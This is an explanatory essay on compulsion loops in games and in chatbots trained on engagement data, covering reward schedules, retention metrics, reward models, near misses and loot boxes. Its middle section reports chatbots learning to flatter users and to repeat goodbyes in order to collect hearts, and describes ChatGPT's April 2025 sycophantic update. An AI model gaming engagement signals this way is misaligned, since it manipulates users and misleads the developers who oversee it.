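# Compulsion Loops in Game Design and in AI Systems Trained on Engagement

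## Game loops, engagement metrics and training on them

A compulsion loop is a cycle of action, reward and new anticipation, arranged so that a person feels driven to repeat it. The term comes from video game design. Chatbot companies now collect much the same data on their users as game studios do, and some train their models on it, so a chatbot could in principle learn a game designer's techniques without anyone building them in.

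The psychology behind compulsion loops is older than the games that use them. Reinforcement happens when an action's consequence makes the action more likely in future. For example, a rat that gets food when it presses a lever will press it more often. A reward schedule is the rule for which actions are rewarded and when. The lever might release food at every press, at every tenth press, or after an unpredictable number of presses that averages ten. Psychologists call the last of these a variable-ratio schedule. Different schedules produce different patterns of pressing, and game designers wondered whether players would respond to them too.

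### Core loops and compulsion loops

A core loop is the cycle of actions a player repeats in a game. The term doesn't imply compulsion, and chess has a core loop too. Skeleton Code Machine's *Core game loop* quotes a similar definition from the studio Riot Games. In a role-playing game, the player fights a monster, collects gold, buys a better sword and fights a stronger monster. In *Game design is simple, actually*, the designer Raph Koster separates two meanings of the term. The first is an operational loop, in which the player looks at a problem, forms a guess, acts and revises the guess. The second is a progression, which he would rather call a spiral because the player repeats the same action in new situations. His example is a game about clicking on a stick. If the stick never moves, the player soon has nothing left to learn, but if it jumps around and the player is timed, there is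 a skill to practise.

Designers never agreed on what "compulsion loop" means. In *Compulsion Loops In The Short, Medium and Long-term*, the studio co-founder Pete Collier (2011) wrote that there is "no official definition" and offered his own: a construct that keeps someone engaged by matching their actions with a suitable level of reward. He wanted games to run three loops at once: one for instant gratification, one for building towards something and one for leaving a legacy. He thought the idea "quite beautiful" where others saw manipulation. His definition is so broad that it covers most good games and would also cover a good novel.

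An article by the analytics company GameAnalytics defines the compulsion loop more narrowly, as a habitual, designed chain of activities that people repeat for a neurochemical reward, either pleasure or relief from pain. It traces the idea's use in games to a 2001 essay by the researcher John Hopson, and its revival to the social games of about 2010 to 2012, especially Zynga's. According to the article, the industry often uses "core loop" and "compulsion loop" interchangeably, but the article distinguishes them by how designers shape the phases of anticipation, action and reward. The farming game *Hay Day*, for instance, builds anticipation by making new players visit a neighbour whose farm is far grander than theirs.

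The GameAnalytics definition requires a compulsion loop to be "designed", so it would exclude a cycle that a chatbot learned in training, however compelling people found it. It seems better to define the loop by its structure and its effect on the person, and to treat who or what created it as a separate question.

Designers themselves also worry about the effects of these loops. An article on the trade site Game Developer describes how a compulsion loop can become a treadmill, in which each upgrade only restores the balance because the opposition has grown equally strong. Koster warns about splendid feedback with no real problem beneath it, which he calls shallow entertainment at the least and exploitative at worst. A diagram of the loop can't show whether a game has these faults, because the arrows are the same either way.

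### What companies measure

Studios mostly track behaviour because they can log it for every player. Session length is the time a person spends in one sitting. The game-engine company Unity also reports sessions per user and daily playing time per active user. Chatbot companies can count messages instead of minutes. Daily active users is the number of different people who use a product on a given day, and weekly and monthly active users are the equivalents for longer periods. The analytics service deltaDNA cautions that the weekly figure includes people who may never come back.

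Retention is the share of users who are still active a given number of days after their first visit. Suppose 1,000 people install a game on 1 March. If 400 of them play on 2 March, day-1 retention is 400 ÷ 1,000, or 40%. If 200 play on 8 March, day-7 retention is 20%, and if 100 play on 31 March, day-30 retention is 10%. These percentages match the industry's rule of thumb. GameAnalytics' *How to think about retention in games* recommends using it only as a reference point, because genres and business models differ.

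This calculation counts only players who were active on day 30 itself, so someone who skipped 31 March but played on 2 April is not part of the 10%. The games company Kongregate calls this strict version "hard" retention and prefers it. Unity's *Rolling Retention vs Retention* explains that rolling retention counts anyone who was active on the chosen day or at any time since. If 50 people missed day 30 but played later, rolling retention for the same group would be 15%.

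Churn occurs when users quit, and it is hard to observe because people who abandon a game rarely announce it. *Game Data Mining Competition on Churn Prediction and Survival Analysis* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2018) reports that only 1% of players of the martial-arts game *Blade & Soul* who had been inactive for over a year had deleted their accounts. Analysts therefore pick a period of inactivity and call it churn. The studies that Lee and colleagues compared used periods from ten days to five weeks. A short period counts people who are on holiday or sitting exams as having quit, while a long one identifies leavers too late to win them back.

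Companies run A/B tests to learn whether a product change affects any of these figures. They randomly assign users to two groups, give one the changed version and the other the current one, and compare the results. Because assignment is random, a large enough difference between the groups can be attributed to the change. Suppose each group has 10,000 new users, and day-30 retention is 10% with the old version and 10.5% with the new. The relative improvement, or lift, is 5%. But the margin of error on the difference is about 0.8 percentage points either way, so the half-point increase could easily be due to chance.

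Meta's tests of its character chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger follow this pattern. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) typically gave each group 10% of the traffic and read the results after a week. They tracked engagement breadth, the average share of periods in which a user engages at all, and engagement depth, the average amount of engagement among users who engage at least once. Depth could rise without anybody chatting more if a new version drove casual users away.

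None of these measures records why people came back. Someone who returns every day for a month may love the product or be trying to quit it.

### From logged reactions to a training signal

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then fine-tune it on examples of good replies and usually apply reinforcement learning next. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this last step. The model writes replies to a prompt, the developers' system rates them, and an update makes highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The rating is the training signal. Engineers also call it a "reward", which is an awkward term because the word usually means a prize or praise given to a person.

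Engagement is difficult to use as a rating because no formula connects a week of user activity to the billions of internal numbers in a model, so developers can't directly work out which numbers to adjust. Instead, they train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how people will react to a reply.

Meta logged, among other things, whether a user continued the conversation within ten minutes of a reply and whether they gave it a thumbs up or a "love" emoji. These logs supply the training data for a reward model. Each reaction becomes a label, 1 if it occurred and 0 if it did not, attached to the reply and the conversation before it. The model takes the reply and conversation as input and outputs a probability p that the reaction will occur. The training penalty is −log p if the reaction occurred and −log(1 − p) if it did not. For a reply that earned a thumbs up, a prediction of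 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.1, and a prediction of 0.1 gives about 2.3. Adjusting the model to reduce this penalty over many examples makes it better at predicting people's reactions.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of the Meta AI assistant gave hearts to roughly one message in a thousand. Because hearts were so rare, the researchers assembled a million examples, 10% of them with hearts, so that the reward model had enough to learn from.

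Developers use the finished reward model in two main ways. One is to choose among several replies to the same prompt, which can differ because a chatbot picks its words partly at random. The developer generates a handful of replies, scores them all and keeps the best. The app company Chai showed the best reply to the user and left the chatbot itself unchanged (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023, *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*). Meta instead added the best replies to the training data if they scored above a threshold, so that the next version of the chatbot would imitate them.

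The other way is to use the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, which changes the chatbot step by step. Han and colleagues combined three reward models, weighting helpfulness at 0.7, safety at 0.3 and predicted hearts at 0, 0.1 or 0.3 in different runs. Their method overlaps with selection, since at each step they sampled four replies and updated the chatbot towards the best of them. A penalty kept the chatbot from drifting too far from its starting point.

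Nie and colleagues decided against using reaction predictors this way. Their users tended to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when saying thanks or goodnight, so the predictor learned to give flattery high scores. Users also pressed the button for final answers but not for clarifying questions, so the predictor learned to score long answers above questions. Meta kept two of the predictors, which estimated whether a user would continue the conversation and whether they would give a thumbs up, to help rank sampled replies. Its reinforcement learning mainly used the choices of trained annotators, but they ranked replies by how engaging they were, so engagement was still the target.

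### Ratings, conversation length and return visits

"Training on engagement" covers very different kinds of signals. One is a rating, which a user chooses to give to a single reply. Ratings give some indication of what pleased users at that moment, but only a minority of users give them.

Conversation length can be measured without asking users to press a feedback button. In Chai's scheme, a reply counted as engaging if the user went on to send at least a set number of further messages, which was just one in the simplest version. Every reply in the log can therefore be labeled automatically. The weakness is that this measure doesn't distinguish fascination from frustration. It counts further messages even when a user is asking the same question for the third time, and finds none when a user leaves after getting a perfect answer.

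Return visits are the closest measure of what companies want, but the hardest to train on. Irvine and colleagues point out that a day-30 retention figure takes thirty days to collect, during which the same users have to stay with the same chatbot. The result is a single outcome for perhaps hundreds of replies, without showing which ones mattered. Han and colleagues list next-day return among the possible signals but warn that long-term signals such as retention are much harder to model.

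So developers usually train on a more immediate signal and check that it correlates with retention. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in days 8 to 14. An increase of ten percentage points in the share of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. For a user with a 20% chance of staying, that means about 21%. The link is modest, and people who already liked the assistant may have been more likely both to give hearts and to stay. Recommender systems show a similar pattern. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes training Pinterest's recommender on downstream signals and using counts of active users as a complementary check on longer-term activity.

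Return visits can shape a chatbot even if it was never trained on them. If a company releases only the updates that do well on retention in A/B tests, it selects for versions that bring people back. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* compares this process to evolution and says the selection pressure is weak because each test yields a single yes or no.

ChatGPT's April 2025 update shows how the routes can combine. OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to its training signals, and the update did well in A/B tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success and that OpenAI picked the version whose users came back more often. The team responsible for the chatbot's tone had objected that it was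 too flattering. OpenAI released it anyway, then began withdrawing it within days. User ratings affected how the model was trained, and return visits affected which version was chosen. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had combined to cause the flattery, so the result can't safely be attributed to either one.

### Built, incidental and learned mechanics

A mechanic that keeps people coming back can have three origins. A built mechanic is one that a designer put in. GameAnalytics gives the example of *Final Fantasy Air Brigade*, whose designers made ordinary battles sometimes offer the chance to capture a Chocobo, the series' giant bird.

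Many chatbots have a button that generates another reply to the same message. Because text generation involves randomness, some of the new replies are dull and an occasional one is wonderful. The person pressing the button therefore faces something close to a variable-ratio schedule, although nobody set the odds of getting a good reply.

A learned mechanic is one that the model acquired from its training signal. The known examples are mostly cruder than a reward schedule. When Han and colleagues optimised too strongly for predicted hearts, their chatbot began repeating closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often gave hearts when ending a conversation, so training reinforced these lines. This is a poor example of a compulsion loop because a goodbye doesn't prolong the conversation, but it does show a chatbot learning a way to collect reactions that its developers had not planned.

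Products can mix these origins. Meta's character chatbots can send pictures that users didn't ask for. Engineers built the feature, and the model learned when to use it from examples that several annotators agreed on.

How a mechanic arose affects who is to blame for it. A built mechanic was chosen by someone. When a mechanic is learned, the developers chose the training signal but may have been surprised by the result, so their fault is closer to negligence than to intent, at least until they notice the mechanic and leave it running. An incidental mechanic may involve no decision beyond the ordinary one to let a chatbot vary its wording.

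A studio can delete a rule from its game, and a chatbot company can reduce the randomness in its replies, but a learned behaviour has no single line of code to delete. OpenAI reduced much of the harm from its April update by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, but it still had to restore the earlier model.

These three kinds of mechanic are detected in different ways. Code and design documents can reveal a built mechanic. An incidental one should already be present before training on engagement, whereas a learned one should appear, or grow stronger, only afterward. The cleanest check is to compare chatbots that differ only in their training signal, as Han and colleagues could with their three weights on hearts. Outsiders usually can't make this comparison because they have only the released chatbot to examine.

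## Variable rewards

People who compare a game to a slot machine usually mean that it rewards players on a variable-ratio schedule. There is strong evidence that such schedules have an unusually powerful effect on behaviour, but it comes mainly from pigeons and rats. There is less evidence from people playing games, and it is mixed.

### The four basic schedules

Around 1930, the American psychologist B. F. Skinner was making food pellets for his rats by hand, and one day he didn't have enough to reward every press of the lever. He rewarded only the first press after each minute had passed, and was amazed that the rats pressed more. Two decades later he began studying such reward schedules in earnest with his colleague Charles Ferster. *Schedules of Reinforcement* (Ferster and Skinner, 1957) drew on some 70,000 hours of recordings, mostly of hungry pigeons pecking at a key on the wall of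 a box.

In the basic schedules, a reward depends either on how many actions the animal has taken (a ratio schedule) or on how much time has passed (an interval schedule), and the number or the time can be fixed or variable. On an interval schedule the animal still has to act to collect the reward, but acting more often doesn't make it available any sooner. The game examples in this table come from Hopson's *Behavioral Game Design* (2001), the essay that introduced game designers to these schedules.

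| Schedule | What earns the reward | Example in a game | Usual pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ratio | A set number of actions | An extra life for every 20 kills | A pause after each reward, then a fast burst |
| Variable ratio | An unpredictable number of actions, around a fixed average | An extra ship after roughly 20 enemy fighters | Fast and steady |
| Fixed interval | The first action after a set time | A power-up that returns 30 minutes after the player takes it | A pause, then more and more frequent checks |
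| Variable interval | The first action after an unpredictable time | A power-up that may return at once or in an hour | Steady but slower |

On a fixed-ratio schedule, the first kill after a reward never earns another, so the player has little reason to make it and tends to pause. Once the player starts again, killing faster brings the next reward sooner. On a variable-ratio schedule, most of that pause disappears because the next kill might earn a reward. According to Hopson, this schedule produces the highest overall activity of the four schedules.

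Ratio schedules produce faster responding than interval schedules, but this pattern is better established than any explanation of it, and psychologists still disagree about the cause. In *Cumulative Record* (B. F. Skinner Foundation), Skinner attributed the difference to which responses are rewarded. On an interval schedule, a reward becomes more likely the longer the animal pauses, so the first response after a pause is often rewarded, whereas on a ratio schedule the rewarded response is likely to fall within a quick run. Baum (2025), in *Explaining Performance on Interval and Ratio Schedules*, argued that previous explanations had failed, partly because they focused on single responses, and proposed one based on overall rates of activity and food.

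### Every tenth kill, or one chance in ten

A game about killing monsters could hand out gems in two ways. In the first version, every tenth monster drops a gem. In the second, each monster has a 1-in-10 chance of dropping one. Both versions average one gem per ten kills, but they feel very different to play.

In the first version, the wait is always ten kills. In the second, each kill has a 0.9 chance of yielding no gem, so the chance of getting none in n kills is 0.9ⁿ. This is 0.53 after six kills and 0.48 after seven, so the median wait is seven kills. The average is still ten because a few waits are very long. Since 0.9³⁰ is about 0.04, about 4% of players, or more than 40,000 in a game with a million, will get nothing from their first 30 kills.

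The two versions also differ in the chance that the next kill will yield a gem. In the first version, a player who is counting knows that the nine kills after a gem will not yield another, so the moment after a gem is a natural time to stop. In the second version, the chance is always 10%, whether the player has just found a gem or has gone 30 kills without one. The player therefore never reaches a natural time to stop or gains a better reason to continue, although a player who has gone a long time without a gem may feel that one is due.

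Strictly speaking, the second version is a random-ratio schedule. Ferster and Skinner's variable-ratio schedules used a series of numbers between set limits, so the wait had a maximum. The difference matters mainly to the unlucky 4%, and writers on games rarely mention it.

### When the rewards stop

Extinction, the decline of a behaviour after its rewards end, can take a long time. Ferster and Skinner describe a pigeon that had been earning food at unpredictable intervals averaging three minutes. After the food stopped, the bird pecked about 6,000 times before its rate fell nearly to zero. At its top speed of just over one peck a second, that would have taken at least an hour and a half. This was only one bird, and it had previously received electric shocks in the same box, so the figure isn't typical.

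Behaviour that was rewarded only some of the time generally lasts longer after the rewards stop than behaviour that was rewarded every time. Psychologists call this the partial reinforcement extinction effect, and *The Dynamics of Rewards and Punishments in Video Games* (Craighead, 2016) cites two experimental papers from 1962 for it.

One explanation is that unpredictable rewards make it hard to notice when the rewards have stopped. If every monster has always dropped a gem, a single miss is a strong hint that the gems have stopped. If every tenth monster has dropped one, the hint comes when the tenth kill yields nothing. If each monster has a 1-in-10 chance of dropping a gem, 20 misses in a row happen about 12% of the time by luck alone, and it takes 29 misses for that probability to fall below 5%.

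Another explanation is that the animal has learned to keep going after a run of failures, because in the past rewards eventually followed. This fits Ferster and Skinner's view that an animal's own recent behaviour is part of the situation it responds to. A pigeon that has always been fed for every peck has never received food after a long run of failures, so it has had no chance to learn to persist through one.

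### Prediction errors

A prediction error is the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. If a gem counts as 1 and no gem as 0, a player who has learned that one monster in ten drops a gem expects 0.1 from each kill. Finding a gem gives a prediction error of 1 − 0.1 = +0.9, and finding none gives 0 − 0.1 = −0.1. If the gem instead drops on exactly every tenth kill, a player who has been counting expects 1 from the tenth kill and gets 1, so the error is 0.

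In simple models of learning, each error shifts the expectation by a fraction of that error. If the fraction is one-tenth, a gem raises the player's expectation from 0.1 to 0.19, and six misses bring it back to about 0.1.

The prediction errors cancel out over time, because one win at +0.9 balances nine misses at −0.1, so random gems aren't better than expected on average. But the errors never end when the gems are random. A player who gets a gem on every tenth try eventually learns the pattern and stops being surprised, while a player with a 10% chance on each try is still surprised by every gem after a thousand hours.

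When the gems stop, players who used to get them only some of the time usually keep playing longer than players who got one every time. The simple prediction-error model predicts the opposite if expectation alone keeps people playing. In the model, each miss reduces the expectation by a tenth of its current value. After ten misses, a player who used to get a gem every time has dropped from 1 to 0.35, while a player who used to get one gem in ten has dropped from 0.1 to 0.035. The model cannot represent a player's suspicion that the rule has changed.

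### Reward variability and addiction

Prediction errors matter to addiction researchers because of dopamine, a brain chemical that many neuroscientists think helps to signal them. On one influential account, addictive drugs act on dopamine directly, which makes the sights and places associated with the drug increasingly compelling. In *Engineered highs*, Clark and Zack (2023) proposed that unpredictable rewards might have a similar effect without a drug. They began with gambling and extended the argument to gaming, shopping, social media and online pornography. Some of these products add newer sources of variability, such as endlessly scrolling feeds and personalised recommendations.

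Variability alone can't cause addiction, since much of ordinary life is unpredictable and few people are addicted to it. According to Clark and Zack, its effect also seems to depend on how the uncertainty unfolds and resolves over time, and on how often a person is exposed to it. A phone can offer a new unpredictable reward every few seconds, for example, while a letterbox fills only once a day.

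Animal experiments provide some support. *Addictive Motivational Scaffolds and the Structure of Social Media* describes one in which animals rewarded on a variable-ratio schedule later made riskier choices than animals rewarded on a fixed-ratio schedule. In another, animals given amphetamine on a variable schedule sought out the drug more. These results suggest that unpredictability can change later behaviour as well as the rate of lever-pressing at the time. But amphetamine is addictive on any schedule, and neither experiment closely resembled a game. The evidence supports roughly the claim in Clark and Zack's subtitle, that variability and frequency are "potential prerequisites" of behavioural addiction.

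### Near misses

A near miss is a loss that looks almost like a win, such as two cherries and a lemon on a slot machine that pays for three cherries. *Vitality structures in 'addictive' game design* quotes Skinner's claim that "almost hitting the jack pot" makes a person more likely to play again. He reasoned that the sight of the winning symbols becomes rewarding because it so often accompanies money.

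In a game of skill, a near miss is useful feedback. *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines* (Pisklak, Yong and Spetch, 2019) gives the example of a basketball player whose throws get closer to the hoop. A near miss on a slot machine contains no information, since each spin is independent of the last. Video games have both kinds. Losing to a boss who had a sliver of health left suggests the player is improving, but narrowly failing to win a random prize doesn't.

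The best-known evidence that near misses prolong gambling is an experiment by Kassinove and Schare. People played a simulated slot machine on which near misses made up 15%, 30% or 45% of spins, and then the wins stopped. After that, the 30% group played an average of 10.3 more spins, compared with 5.9 for the 15% group and 6.7 for the 45% group. Côté and colleagues found that people whose wins had stopped played longer if near misses continued. *Gambling and virtual reality* cites brain scans in which near misses activated some of the same reward circuits as wins. *Trait self-responsibility modulates neural responses to near-miss loss* summarises behavioural research in which near misses felt worse than ordinary losses but left people more motivated to continue.

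Pisklak and colleagues found serious problems with both behavioural experiments. Kassinove and Schare had removed the near misses along with the wins before measuring how long people kept playing, so it is puzzling that near misses made a difference. In Côté's experiment, a near miss came before every win during the first phase. Anyone who saw a near miss had a 75% chance of winning on the next spin, so players had a good reason to continue that they wouldn't have on a real slot machine.

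Most replications have not found a clear effect of near misses. Reid repeated an early study twice without finding a significant effect. Ghezzi and colleagues ran three experiments and found that the frequency of near misses mattered in only one, where 66% was the most effective frequency. Records from 36 people playing electronic roulette in a casino showed no sign that near misses led to more bets or longer play.

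In their own tests, Pisklak and colleagues trained pigeons on a slot machine made of three lights, which gave food on one play in five. Then they stopped the food and replaced the wins with either near misses or "far misses", in which only the last two lights matched. In one version the birds averaged 613 pecks with near misses and 784 with far misses. In another they averaged 678 with near misses and 573 with far misses. Neither difference was statistically significant, nor was the difference among 178 students who played a similar game for money.

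These null results are weaker evidence than they appear. In a final experiment, the researchers gave pigeons a light that reliably signalled food. The birds clearly learned what it meant, but it didn't keep them pecking longer once the food had stopped. If the method can't detect the effect of a signal that does predict food, it may also miss a real effect of near misses. The same doubt applies to the famous positive results, which relied on the same kind of test.

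In *Scratch Card Near-Miss Outcomes Increase the Urge to Gamble*, Stange and Dixon (2020) had 137 students each win $5 on one scratch card and lose on the next, then choose whether to spend the $5 on a third. Students whose losing card was a near miss reported a stronger urge to gamble than those who had an ordinary loss. But only 16% of the near-miss group bought a third card, compared with 21% of the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, so they couldn't change them afterwards to get a more favorable result.

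The simulation study *Investigating Outcome Types and Betting Strategies in Roulette* also repeats the older conclusion that near misses on 30% of spins increase persistence. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that near misses make people want to keep playing. It is unclear whether they do keep playing. The reaction also seems open to change. *Derived Relations and Attentional Bias for Near-Misses in Slot Machines* reports that gamblers who learned to think of a near miss as a loss paid less attention to near misses than those who learned to think of it as "almost".

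### From pigeons to players

Ferster and Skinner noted surprisingly similar performances in pigeons, mice, rats, dogs, cats and monkeys. A textbook figure, Macmillan's *Intermittent reinforcement schedules*, applies the main contrasts to people, who also respond faster on ratio schedules than on interval ones, and more consistently when rewards are unpredictable. But a player, unlike a hungry pigeon shut in a laboratory box with one thing to do, can stop and do something else.

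Students in Pisklak and colleagues' experiment were free to leave. For at least the first 300 plays, each play cost 5 cents and had a 1-in-5 chance of returning 40 cents, for an average profit of 3 cents. Even though the rewards were unpredictable and staying was profitable on average, 118 of the 296 students (40%) left before finishing those 300 plays, which would have taken as little as 12 minutes.

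People also seem to give up much sooner than pigeons when rewards stop. Kassinove and Schare's gamblers made six to ten more spins, while Pisklak's pigeons pecked hundreds of times. The comparison is rough, because each spin cost money and a peck took almost no effort. Still, someone playing a game at home is more like the gamblers, because both can walk away and the pigeons couldn't.

A schedule that makes people act quickly may not be one they would choose. In *Reward Preference in Video Games*, a Princeton master's thesis, Kao (2012) tested this with 1,459 people recruited online. They killed monsters in rounds that usually lasted a minute, and before each round they chose between two worlds that differed only in colour and in how they awarded points. One world always gave 10 points per monster. The other gave varying points that averaged 10, and Kao used a different kind of variation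 with each group.

Players preferred slightly variable rewards to fixed ones. When each monster was worth anything from 5 to 15 points, they chose the variable world in 2.87 of 5 rounds (57%). They also preferred it when monsters were worth either 5 or 15. The preference disappeared when the range widened to between 0 and 20. When monsters gave either 0 or 20, players divided their rounds about evenly but rated the fixed world as more enjoyable. When a monster gave 50 points about one time in five and otherwise nothing, they chose the fixed world more often and rated it higher. One participant wrote that fights without a reward "feel pointless".

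That last version is the closest to a slot machine, and players rejected it most clearly. Kao couldn't tell whether the zeros or the wider range put them off. A few one-minute rounds also can't show what happens over months, when a rare prize may have gained a history and become something to brag about. Players often said they chose the variable world because it gave more points, but in practice it gave slightly fewer.

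Experiments with real games are scarce. Craighead mentions one by Chumbley and Griffiths, in which players who received more rewards relative to punishments said they were more willing to keep playing. This is evidence for the effect of generous rewards rather than unpredictable ones.

Craighead examined whether commercial games use partial reinforcement, as researchers had mostly assumed. She had 16 students with little gaming experience each play one of three games, recorded 40 minutes of play from each, and had assistants code the rewards and punishments. She concluded that only *The Mighty Quest for Epic Loot*, a game about raiding castles, resembled partial reinforcement. The shooter *Team Fortress 2* and the space game *Destination Sol* looked more like continuous reinforcement, in which every relevant action earns a reward.

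The classification is shaky because Craighead based it on how much the number of rewards varied between 15-second stretches of play, while a schedule describes rewards per action. If a game gives a coin for every kill and the kills come in bunches, the coins will arrive unevenly even though the schedule is predictable. Her statistical tests also found no significant trend in rewards over time in any of the games. Her study is more useful as a warning against assuming that all games work like slot machines than as a measure of how many do.

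### Hopson's two essays

John Hopson published *Behavioral Game Design* in 2001, when he was a psychology graduate student who had never worked in the games industry. He explained the four schedules to designers and suggested how to use them. He recommended a variable-ratio schedule to make players "play hard". To make them "play forever", he advised always giving them a reason to take the next action, either through variable rewards or by having them work to prevent a loss.

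Hopson also explained how to avoid driving players away. One danger was the lull after a reward, when a player who has just gained a level knows the next is hours away. He suggested offering something else to do in the meantime. The other danger was a sudden drop in rewards. He described a chimpanzee that worked happily for lettuce until it received a grape, then threw the next piece of lettuce at the experimenter. He also described a pigeon whose food had stopped, which attacked a second pigeon tethered nearby that had never had any of the food. A player who keeps going after the rewards end may well be furious too.

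Hopson said he was offering a primer rather than a blueprint, though his recipes sound sinister out of context. He compared behavioural experiments to an X-ray, which shows the bones of an arm but not the muscle and skin.

By 2012 Hopson was head of user research at Bungie, the studio that created *Halo*, and his essay was famous enough to be assigned as homework and to draw accusations of promoting addiction. In *10 Years of Behavioral Game Design with Bungie's Research Boss*, Hopson (2012) wrote that the power of these techniques had been "radically overstated by both enthusiasts and critics". The enthusiasts were developers who thought a good reward structure could replace fun, but they had to compete with games that had both. The critics thought reward schedules could overpower a player's will. Hopson responded with the example of a coffee shop's loyalty card, which offers a reward of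 real value, a free latte after ten purchases, without anyone thinking the customer is helpless.

The loyalty card is a poor comparison because it uses a fixed-ratio schedule, and the critics are mostly worried about variable ones. Kao's example of the bakery chain Panera is better, because its card gives out free pastries and drinks unpredictably. That card doesn't seem to have caused widespread compulsive buying either, which supports Hopson's case. But a person can buy only so many lunches in a day, and if Clark and Zack are right about frequency, a game that offers a chance at a reward every few seconds could have a much stronger effect.

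Hopson proposed that a reward schedule is ethically acceptable if the designer believes players will have more fun by following it than they would otherwise. This test relies heavily on the designer's sincerity, but a sincere designer can be wrong. The test also doesn't work for a mechanic that a chatbot learned in training, since there may be no designer who believed anything about it.

Any pattern in how a game gives rewards is a schedule, whether or not its makers think of it that way. Hopson noted that designers were putting random loot drops in their games years before anybody identified them as variable-ratio schedules. They didn't need Skinner's theory to build the drops, and presumably kept them because players seemed to like them.

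## Loot boxes

Random drops take time but no money. Studios can also charge for random rewards, usually through loot boxes. A loot box is a game item with randomly chosen contents that players obtain by paying or by playing. It might hold a sword, a costume or a footballer, and players see which only when they open it. Amano and Simonov (2024), in *What Makes Players Pay?*, put spending on loot boxes at more than $15 billion in 2020.

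How common loot boxes are depends on which games one counts. *Better than industry self-regulation*, a study of mobile games in South Korea, cites the European age-rating authority's figure of 2–3% of console and PC games and an academic estimate of 36% for the most-played PC games on the Steam store. *Deceptively Framed Lotteries in Consumer Markets* (2025) gives a figure of about 60% for top-grossing mobile games in 2020. Some well-known games have since stopped selling them, including *Brawl Stars* and *Overwatch 2*, according to Meschik, Hammer and colleagues in *Heavy spenders in digital games* (2026).

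### Drops, boxes, packs and slot machines

Loot boxes resemble random drops, trading-card packs and slot machines, but the four differ in what the player pays, what the prizes are worth outside the game and how much the player knows about the odds.

| | What the player pays | Can the player sell the prize? | Does the player see the odds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random drop | Time | Only if the game allows trading | Usually not |
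| Loot box | Money, game currency or time | In some games | Varies from full odds to none |
| Trading-card pack | Money | Yes | Rarely in full |
| Slot machine | Money | The prize is money | Varies by country, often only an average payout |

A card can resell for far more or less than the price of its pack. Xiao, Zendle and colleagues (2025), in *Card pack and loot box spending are both positively correlated*, give the example of a *Magic: The Gathering* pack that cost about $4 in April 2023. Its rare-card slot might hold a card worth $33.28 or, much more likely, one worth 25 cents. Buyers seldom know the odds. Xiao, Lo and Xiaoyu (2026) found that 80% of the physical card packs they examined had no odds on the packaging, and none gave the odds for every card.

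Unlike a slot machine, which often pays nothing, a loot box always contains something. Petrova (2026) explains in *Buying video game loot boxes linked to higher rates of problem gambling* that developers can therefore argue that the buyer never loses. This argument is hard to accept when the box contains an unwanted duplicate of a costume the buyer already has.

A better test of whether a loot box is gambling is whether players can turn its prizes into money. Ballou, Gbadamosi and Zendle (2022), in *The hidden intricacy of loot box design*, describe a scheme by Nielsen and Grabarczyk in which a random reward is gambling only if both the stake and the prize have real-money value. By that test, a slot machine is gambling, and a box of costumes that players can't trade is not. However, players find ways to trade outside the game, so a prize with no official price may still be worth real money.

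### Rarity, duplicates and deadlines

Most loot boxes sort their prizes into rarity tiers. The Japanese puzzle game that Amano and Simonov studied had about 2,000 characters in seven tiers, and the rarer ones were stronger. Its purchase screen gave the probability of each tier. *Counter-Strike* shows the tier of each possible item but not precise probabilities, according to *Deceptively Framed Lotteries in Consumer Markets*.

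Even accurate odds for a tier can mislead a player who wants one particular prize. If the top tier has a 1% chance and contains 20 equally likely characters, the chance of getting a given one is 1 in 2,000. Videos of other people's openings add to the false impression, since streamers publish edited reels of their best wins.

Duplicates make a complete collection much more expensive than it looks. With ten equally likely prizes, the first box always yields a new one, but a player who has nine needs ten more boxes on average to get the last. The whole set takes about 29 boxes on average, and a set of 100 prizes takes about 519. *Brawlhalla* prevents duplicates, and *Hearthstone* lets players turn spare cards into material for making others. Ballou and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that such conversions may encourage people to keep spending, because every box then yields at least a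 consolation prize.

A time limit on a prize makes it harder for a patient player to get it for free. If the prize is always available, she can save the free draws she earns and wait. If it disappears on Sunday and she has saved 30 draws, each with a 1% chance of winning it, she has a 26% chance of getting it. If those draws fail, she must pay for more or miss the prize.

In-game currency makes the price harder to see. In the puzzle game, players could often buy 12 coins for $8.10, and one loot box cost five coins. The bundle covered two boxes at about $3.38 each and left two coins, three short of another box. Ballou and colleagues suggest that people spend more because they dislike wasting such leftovers. Players also earned coins by playing, which accounted for 93% of all the coins they received, so some could get a box for free while others paid a lot for the same one.

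British players interviewed for *It's the Attraction of Winning That Draws You in* described long, theatrical loot box openings that hinted at a star footballer before producing "some bum". Some found these near misses especially engaging. *Rare Loot Box Rewards Trigger Larger Arousal and Reward Responses*, a laboratory study by Larche, Chini and colleagues (2019), found that rarer prizes gave people a stronger urge to open more boxes. But Stange and Dixon found with scratch cards that a stronger urge doesn't always lead to more purchases.

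### Guarantees after many failures

Many games guarantee players the prize after enough failed attempts, which players call a pity system. Gan (2022), in *Gacha Game*, traces it to *Granblue Fantasy*, which in 2016 introduced a guarantee after 300 purchases. Gacha games, which are named after Japanese capsule-toy machines and earn most of their income from loot boxes, widely adopted the idea.

In a game where each draw has a 1% chance of yielding the prize and the hundredth draw is certain to yield it, the chance of failing 99 times in a row is 0.99⁹⁹, or about 0.37. About 37% of players who keep drawing until they win therefore reach the guarantee. The average number of draws is the sum of the chances that each draw will be needed. The first is always needed, the second has a 0.99 chance of being needed, the third 0.99², and so on up to the hundredth. The sum is (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) ÷ 0.01, or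 about 63 draws.

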